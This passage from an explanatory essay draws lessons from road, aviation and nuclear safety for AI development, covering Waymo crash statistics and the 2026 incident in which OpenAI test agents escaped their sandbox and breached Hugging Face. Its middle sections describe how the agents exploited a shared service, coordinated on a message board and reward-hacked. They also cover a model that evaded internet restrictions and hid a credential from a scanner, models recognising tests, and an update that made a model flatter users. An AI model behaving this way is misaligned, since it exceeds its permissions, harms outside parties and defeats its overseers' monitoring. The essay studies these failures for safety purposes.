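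Prosecutors also focused on the operator. They decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

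The case for punishment is stronger here than it was for the Lion Air pilots, because looking at a phone is a choice that a threat might deter. But the threat would have to keep every operator alert through thousands of nearly uneventful hours. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving, which helps even when the operator is looking away.

### Waymo's crash record

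Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
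| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. If the human rate is exactly right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo had about 183 crashes with any injury, compared with the 1,024 that human drivers would have had, and the interval for that reduction is 79 to 85 percent.

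The fairness of the comparison with human drivers is therefore a bigger concern than chance. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day.

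Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made a more independent comparison for 2021 to 2024 in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), though they still relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that the companies had written. Because companies had to report even trivial scrapes, the researchers read each report and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 of the 372 reported crashes of Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a reduction of 68 percent, with a confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent.

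The result depends on those judgements. If the researchers had counted all 372 crashes, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. However, they counted only 64, including the doubtful cases, and would have had to count about 203 for the two rates to be equal.

The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found a rate of only 1.27. Much of this gap is probably because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives extra weight to busy districts, while the IIHS study made no correction and covered the whole urban area. Waymo's latest San Francisco rate is 90 percent below its own benchmark but would be only about 47 percent below the IIHS figure.

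Some kinds of crash are also too rare for a firm conclusion. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They had only three crashes with cyclists, and the confidence interval ranged from 62 percent fewer than human drivers to almost four times as many. Waymo's newer and larger data set is much more reassuring, with nine crashes that injured cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The empty cars can't explain the similar fall in airbag deployments, because airbags also deploy in an empty car.

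Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 271 million miles would lead to about six fatal crashes. If Waymo had three, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the results may not hold elsewhere. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than human drivers is too low a standard. The IIHS researchers partly agree, because their figures for human drivers include drunk and distracted ones. A comparison with sober professional drivers would be a harder test, and more relevant to a city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace its taxi drivers.

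Miller (2026) quotes and rejects a claim by the group Impact NYC that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire drivers. Any such comparison has to rely on Waymo's record in other cities and a very small number of serious crashes, so it can't support much confidence either way. Waymo says no public data exist for comparing it with taxi drivers across a wide range of crashes.

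Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that other companies do not publish their mileage, so even less can be said about their safety. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a General Motors company, that a person might have reported to the police, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that number is high or low for the distance driven. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies, but this can't show which company crashes more often.

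Waymo writes a safety case to justify running its cars without drivers and checks each new version of the system against set criteria, while Uber's self-driving unit lacked adequate risk assessment. Their records differ as one would expect if safety engineering works. But Uber was testing immature software in 2018, and Waymo's figures cover only cars it had already judged ready to run without drivers. Because the companies were at different stages of development, comparing them can't show how much of the difference came from safety engineering.

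### School buses and a doubtful repair

A fleet with a low crash rate can still have a specific dangerous fault. The Austin school district documented 19 cases in which Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 and said it had finished updating their software in November.

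In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, began investigating whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements could be true if later updates solved the problem, but a car is also cited only if somebody sees and reports it.

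If a Waymo car passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody, the event does not appear in the company's crash figures. Waymo could still learn from these near misses by counting how often its cars meet a stopped school bus and how often they pass it. It could tell from that rate within weeks whether an update had worked, whereas waiting for injuries could take years, and a child could die in that time. Every car runs the same software, so a flaw can recur in several cities until a good update corrects it in all of them.

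Waymo issued another recall in June 2026 because a software fault let its cars enter areas closed for construction. In November, California banned the cars from its freeways after some had driven into closed sections, according to the Albanian news report *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents got out through flaws in an internal service that many tests shared, and then used login details that people had left exposed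 online.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of source code. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its own customers' data were not affected. Nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they did breach its systems, so this was an accident rather than a near miss.

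OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in, which took place from 11 to 13 July. A further alert, on 19 July, came too late to prevent it:

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the shared service as a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the message board in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
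| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents made the service unavailable, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Staff repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert | Responders began stopping the test within six hours |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The responders already knew that agents were exchanging messages and using the service to reach other parts of the network, but decided that this did not justify stopping the test.

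The repair in early July was a quick cycle of fly-fix-fly. Staff closed the flaws they had found, removed the login details shared between the tests, and told the service's developer about the vulnerability. On 8 July, the day after testing resumed, agents reached the internet again, and they later used another, previously unknown flaw to get further. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered. They therefore treated the incident as damage to a service, when the more important hazard was that agents in separate tests were helping one another to get out.

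Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether any OpenAI data had been affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible, and it disclosed this publicly a day later.

OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, although the June alert looks clearer in hindsight than it was, and security teams see many alerts that lead to nothing. As with the near collisions around Washington's airport, people had recorded the danger before the accident. A rule for how to respond to those warnings would have helped more than better detection.

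### Why the agents left the test

The agents were looking for ways to pass the test. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said that some of them might be impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to work longer.

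Training had encouraged this behaviour. Developers train such models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. Sometimes a model earns the reward in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed past training, it found that such cheating had increased as training continued.

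Each of these conditions was manageable by itself. An impossible task wastes computing time if the agent gives up, and a persistent agent may do little harm if it can't reach anything outside its test. The shared service connected these conditions by supplying the agents with software, carrying their messages and giving them a way out of the test, so its weaknesses undermined several protections at once. OpenAI now says its controls need to be independent of one another, much as nuclear engineers concluded about reactors.

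This explanation comes from OpenAI's own report. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, also assessed the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI drew on their assessment in its analysis.

### What OpenAI says its safeguards would have done

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have made such an attack much less likely. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems outside its task. It reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. It gives a similar figure for Codex, its programming product, and calls those experiments preliminary.

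OpenAI also tested an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen. The company says the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. It also says that a newer system, which monitors agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

These are the company's own retrospective claims, and it designed the new test after learning what had gone wrong. The report does not give the number of harmless runs that the reviewer and the monitor would also have flagged. This matters because a system that raises constant false alarms is easy to ignore. Monitoring written reasoning also works only if agents write down their plans. Some agents tried to hide their cheating from the grading software but described these attempts openly in their reasoning, and future models may be less open.

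Even a hundredfold reduction might leave some agents willing to attack. If 500 agents would otherwise join an attack, about five still would, and one can be enough if it shares what it finds. The effect could also be larger than this, because messages from some agents led others to abandon their assigned tasks.

An early alert prevents an accident only if someone acts on it. The 27 June alert reached people two weeks before the break-in, but the test continued. If the new monitor would have given a day's warning, as claimed, OpenAI would have had another chance to stop the test but might not have taken it.

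Under its new response rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Previously, responders needed a reason to stop a test. OpenAI is also building software that will end a test if nobody responds, and is deciding in advance who has the authority to stop work.

Other changes make it harder for agents to escape. OpenAI is restricting connections to the internet, running risky code inside stronger isolation, and adding a second layer of network controls in case the first fails. It also plans to penalise unsafe behaviour during training and to use its own models to search for weaknesses in its test environments. The plan does not include a check that every test task has a solution, although impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Removing them would take little work and would not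 depend on anyone noticing an alert.

### How far the lesson travelled

The lesson from the warnings did not spread far even within OpenAI. A team saw the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not understand the board's importance. On 6 July, OpenAI told the service's developer about a software flaw. The developer could then correct its product, but other AI companies could not learn from this disclosure that agents in separate tests might cooperate to escape.

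OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, eight weeks after the team's first observation. It has since presented its findings at a security conference and published an unusually detailed report that other developers can learn a lot from. But companies running similar tests in June had little opportunity to learn from what OpenAI's staff had already seen. The nuclear industry had the same problem before Three Mile Island, when the warning from Davis-Besse did not reach other plants.

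It will also be hard to tell whether OpenAI's corrections work. Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can check whether its cars crash less often after a change. OpenAI's report doesn't include a comparable count of the company's tests. A year without another break-in could mean that the new controls work or that OpenAI ran fewer dangerous tests.

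## Which safety methods transfer to AI development

AI developers disagree about whether learning by trial and error is still safe enough. On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI found evidence that its agents might have broken into Hugging Face, it published a defence of *iterative deployment*. This means giving a new system to a few people, watching what it does, and correcting it before releasing it more widely. In October, David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

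### The case for each side

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work by itself for very long periods. In one internal test, the model was told to post its results only on the company's messaging system, but it followed the benchmark's rules, which called for a public posting. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its internet access, although earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

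OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers will always discover some problems only in use.

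Robinson thinks this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also wants new science for making models behave well when nobody is watching, before companies build much more capable ones. His main reason, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, is that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single meltdown. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

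Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy over decades, which leaves time to adapt. They think familiar safety measures work as well for AI as for other software, including monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each program only the access it needs. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports them, because a shared service and exposed login details made it possible, and security engineers already knew how to deal with both. But slow adoption elsewhere does not prevent accidents inside the companies that develop AI, where staff use new models long before the public does.

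Robinson's two comparisons support different conclusions. If Downer is right, airliners became reliable largely through trial and error, which would have caused far too much harm with nuclear reactors. Iterative deployment is therefore reasonable as long as AI accidents resemble failed rocket launches, but reckless if one could be as bad as a meltdown or worse.

OpenAI's example shows that limited use can reveal faults that tests miss, but a limited release only limits the harm if the system stays where its developers put it. While OpenAI was learning from limited use, a worse accident developed at Hugging Face, where most of the activity came from a research model that had not been released to anyone. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and certain training runs, which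 it considered the riskiest, so it did not monitor some other runs in which models could use tools.

### Hazard analysis

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (September 2025), Simon Mylius notes that AI companies describe finding hazards through workshops, discussions and expert forecasts, but not through any structured method. He applies STPA to an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's confidential code.

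Much of the method carries over unchanged. The diagram of who controls what can include staff, ordinary programs and AI models, and analysts can draw it without understanding how a model works internally. The main change is that an AI agent, unlike a train door, may work against its controls. One of the monitors in Mylius's diagram is another copy of the agent it watches, so analysts have to consider whether the two might cooperate.

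Two entries in Mylius's list resemble what happened at OpenAI ten months later. In one, an agent uses file storage to keep information that a memory reset should have erased. In the other, staff wait too long to shut the system down after an agent tries to send data out. This is some evidence that the method can find such problems in advance, because he could not have known about the break-in. But the match is loose, since his agent leaves notes for itself, while OpenAI's agents left messages for agents in other tests. He also took his 18 hazards from an existing analysis of threats, so the example does not show that STPA would have found them.

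The method's four questions can also apply to a single decision. After the outage in early July, OpenAI's staff repaired the shared service and then had to decide whether to resume the test.

| Way of being unsafe | The command "resume the test" |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The test stays off although it is safe, and staff find out what the model can do only after people are using it |
| Given when it causes a hazard | Agents in separate tests can still exchange messages or reach the internet |
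| Too early or out of order | The service works again, but nobody has found out what the agents were using it for |
| Applied too long | The test has no end date and continues after new warning signs |

The analysts would then ask why staff might resume the test too early. One reason, as at OpenAI, is that staff see the incident as damage to a service and have not heard what other teams have seen, so they may think they only need to know that the service works again.

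This leads to a requirement that someone read the agents' logs and ask other teams about similar behaviour before anyone restarts a test after an outage. The Minuteman order of preference, though, ranks design changes above rules for staff. If each test had used its own copy of the service, the agents would have had no shared place to leave messages. OpenAI reported in August that it had removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

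Hindsight makes this example look much easier than the real task, because the table covers only the decision that turned out to matter. OpenAI's staff made many others that summer. Mylius numbers at least 24 commands in his system. At four questions per command, his analysts would have had at least 96 to answer, and most of the answers would never have led to an accident.

A fairer test would use incidents the analysts have not heard about. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of such incidents, including attempts to get around safeguards. A company could give two groups of analysts the same description of a test environment, ask one to use STPA and the other to hold an ordinary workshop, and then check the hazards each group lists against the company's unpublished records.

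### Safety cases

AI researchers have enthusiastically adopted safety cases, but specialists in the method think the researchers have left out much of it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most AI safety cases argue only that a finished model is safe to release. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and keep revising it until they retire the system. For example, an aircraft engine is acceptable because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence.

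For an AI model, a safety case of this kind would cover earlier choices, such as whether to remove information about biological weapons from the training data. It would also cover the period before release, when agents broke into Hugging Face. A safety case limited to whether the public could safely use the model would have missed that accident.

Feakins and colleagues also find weak arguments. One published example gives evidence that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports that claim. This makes the claim hard to challenge. By contrast, because the insulin pump's developers had stated what the tests were supposed to show, a critic could point out that the testers had considered only adults.

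The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce strong safety cases and would prefer that they focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. Both descriptions can be accurate, and the Nimrod's safety case was an example of the weak kind that Greenblatt worries about.

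The comparison with aircraft engines is also limited by how little AI developers understand about the effects of training. An engineer can use physics to explain why a thicker blade is less likely to break, but AI developers often can't explain why a change in training makes a model more honest, or predict whether the improvement will last. Even if they record every decision, they may still have a poor argument that those decisions made the model safe.

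OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty on 29 September 2026, when it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and said that the complexity of new models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this stage, not internal use or public release, whereas most of the academic proposals concentrate on release. Feakins and colleagues would want one argument that connects training, internal use and release.

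By 18 November, OpenAI was saying that it had already introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. This is a change from relying mainly on tests of a finished model. Whether it prevents accidents will depend on how hard the reviewers look for reasons a model might be unsafe, as it did with the Nimrod aircraft.

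### Who can stop a training run

OpenAI's September guidelines also ask staff to list possible reasons for failure before a run begins, and require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This resembles the US Navy's rule that three offices must agree before a submarine goes to sea. But all three approvers work for OpenAI, whose product would be delayed if they refused. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would add the board and some of the technical staff, so that the power to object is not confined to one level of management.

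OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, and its nonprofit foundation has a board committee on safety and security. OpenAI says the group may review the company's decisions and the committee may oversee them. An arrangement like the one recommended after the *Columbia* accident would go further by requiring outside review and giving the reviewers their own budget.

In September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration mistake to reach the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Under OpenAI's new response rules, staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the run.

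华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensational Chinese retelling of Robinson's essay, gives a less reassuring account of what appears to be the same incident. It reports that the model did not shut down automatically and someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If so, staff either missed their deadline by about two hours or first thought the alert was false. Detection was much faster than in July, but the response again took too long.

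Robinson also writes, according to the same article, that he never knowingly met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or preventing reactor meltdowns. Hiring such people would be quicker than most of his proposals. They would still have to learn how AI models fail, just as aircraft engineers had to learn about software.

### Learning from incidents

Investigators of AI accidents have some advantages over plane crash investigators. They can run the same agent many times from a similar starting point, and they may have a record of its reasoning. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face break-in with its new monitoring switched on. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Replays are only approximate. In earlier work, OpenAI found that a model did not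 always repeat its behaviour, partly because its choices are random and partly because staff could not recreate the original conditions exactly.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose looking for three kinds of causes:

- **The system:** how developers trained the model, what standing instructions they gave it, and the software that connects it to its tools.
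- **The context:** the task, the tools available and the information the agent found.
- **Cognitive errors:** mistakes in how the agent understood its situation, made a decision or carried it out.

For the Hugging Face break-in, the first category would include training that had rewarded cheating, and the second would include impossible tasks and the shared service. The third fits less well, because the agents were very capable and the problem was what they were doing.

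Investigators of these causes need logs of what the agent did, details of how developers built it, and information about its tools. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack this information because companies consider it sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that companies keep it and give it to investigators on request. OpenAI's September guidelines suggest storing agents' records in a form that nobody can alter later, which would help keep the logs reliable.

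Near misses are also common enough to measure. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, according to Asianet Newsable. At that rate, about 3,100 runs each of the old and new versions would usually be enough to show that a change had halved the number of attempts. Showing that a factory had halved its rate of serious accidents might take centuries.

Companies would first have to agree on what to count. Thezvi criticises OpenAI's guidelines on this point, arguing that every attempt should count as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. Aviation's experience supports him, because the United crew that narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles had useful information to report even though there was no accident.

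Punishment can make records less reliable in AI development too. Ezell and colleagues describe research in which developers penalised models for writing about cheating in their reasoning. This could lead a model to keep cheating without writing about it, much as Dutch controllers filed fewer reports after their colleagues were prosecuted. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to avoid this by hiding the model's reasoning from the software that assigns rewards.

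### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

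These laws apply less clearly to accidents during testing. California's definition covers loss of control of a model only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer, but not in tests designed to provoke deception. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and happened during a test, so the law may not have required a report.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework applies to the company's released models but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight.

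The audit requirements are weaker than the reporting requirements. California makes large developers publish how they use outside assessors but does not require an independent audit. The European code generally expects an outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. Neither arrangement resembles the regular peer inspections of American nuclear plants.

A report to a government also does not automatically reach other developers, who may be running similar tests. A reporting law could help much more if the receiving agency removes confidential details and circulates the rest quickly, as NASA does for pilots.

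Liability is another way to put pressure on developers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has pointed to companies' civil and criminal liability for harm by their agents. Unlike blaming operators, liability threatens the people who can change the design. But it may also discourage openness, because a company that expects legal action over reported incidents has a reason to count fewer of them. Florida's attorney general, for example, asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT after reports of tens of thousands of incidents.

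### Where AI differs from older technologies

Standards for aircraft software depend on written requirements that testers can check. AI developers don't write a requirement for each thing a model does, because its behaviour emerges from training that rewards results. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues report that each change in the update had looked beneficial, but that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. Testers following a standard that checked each change separately would have approved them all.

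The usual approach is to write requirements for the system around the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Engineers can check whether an agent has any connection to the internet much as they check other software. This works best during training. After release, an agent that books flights or repairs a company's software needs access to real systems, so its own behaviour matters more. OpenAI says it relies more on isolation during training and more on the model's behaviour after release.

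Estimates of accident probability assume a failure rate that stays roughly constant. For AI, the rate can change with each new model and with the length of the task. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping its test environment on each attempt. The chance that it has escaped is about 1 percent after 100 attempts and 63 percent after 10,000. A short test would make the environment look secure, just as a ten-minute test would have missed the model that spent an hour getting past its restrictions.

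OpenAI bases its tests on real incidents and makes them as long as the work the model will do. It reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures. The tests also have to change as models become more persistent, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next.

Testing AI has a further problem that aircraft engineers don't face. AI models are getting better at recognising tests and might behave differently in real use, as Robinson warns in The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. If a model misbehaves in one real task in 100, but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those, testers will see it misbehave in only one test in 1,000. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in this underestimate. This weakens any safety case that relies on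 test results.

OpenAI's September guidelines recommend measuring how often a model recognises a test and setting a limit above which a training run can't proceed. The company also monitors models in real use. Both sides of the argument about trial and error can cite the fact that models recognise tests. If tests are misleading, developers need to watch what models do in practice, as OpenAI says, but each release is also more dangerous than the tests suggested, as Robinson argues.

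An AI monitor and the model it checks can have a common-cause failure, just as ice can block two airspeed sensors at once. Shared flaws are likely when one model is a copy of the other or when developers trained both on similar data. OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in its test environments, and those models may overlook the same things as the models being tested.

Like nuclear engineers, OpenAI combines safeguards that work in different ways. One monitor examines activity inside the model, others read the model's reasoning and actions, and separate network controls restrict what the model can reach. The company says it designed the network controls so that a single break-in would not be enough to reach the internet. It could measure how independent the monitors are by planting thousands of dangerous actions in test records and counting how often two monitors miss the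 same one. This would provide more evidence about rare failures than engineers could ever have gathered for flight computers.

Irreversible harm is the most serious obstacle to learning from mistakes. When OpenAI's model posted its results publicly, staff quickly withdrew them, but others had already seen the method. Six successive record-setting entries on the benchmark cited it, including one by a model from Anthropic. This information was harmless, but a company would have the same difficulty recalling instructions for a weapon or a stolen copy of a dangerous model.

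OpenAI has responded by holding back models and training its most advanced ones without a live internet connection. In August it estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It had also paused some training for two weeks. Robinson would accept longer delays, because he does not think developers yet know how to make a highly capable model safe.

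Developers could combine the two positions by treating irreversible harms as Google's engineers treat privacy breaches, with an error budget of zero. They would need strong evidence of safety before any activity that could cause such a harm, and could keep learning from mistakes in other activities. But it is difficult to decide in advance which activities could cause irreversible harm. In June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents in its tests were exchanging messages and did not think that was a reason to stop.
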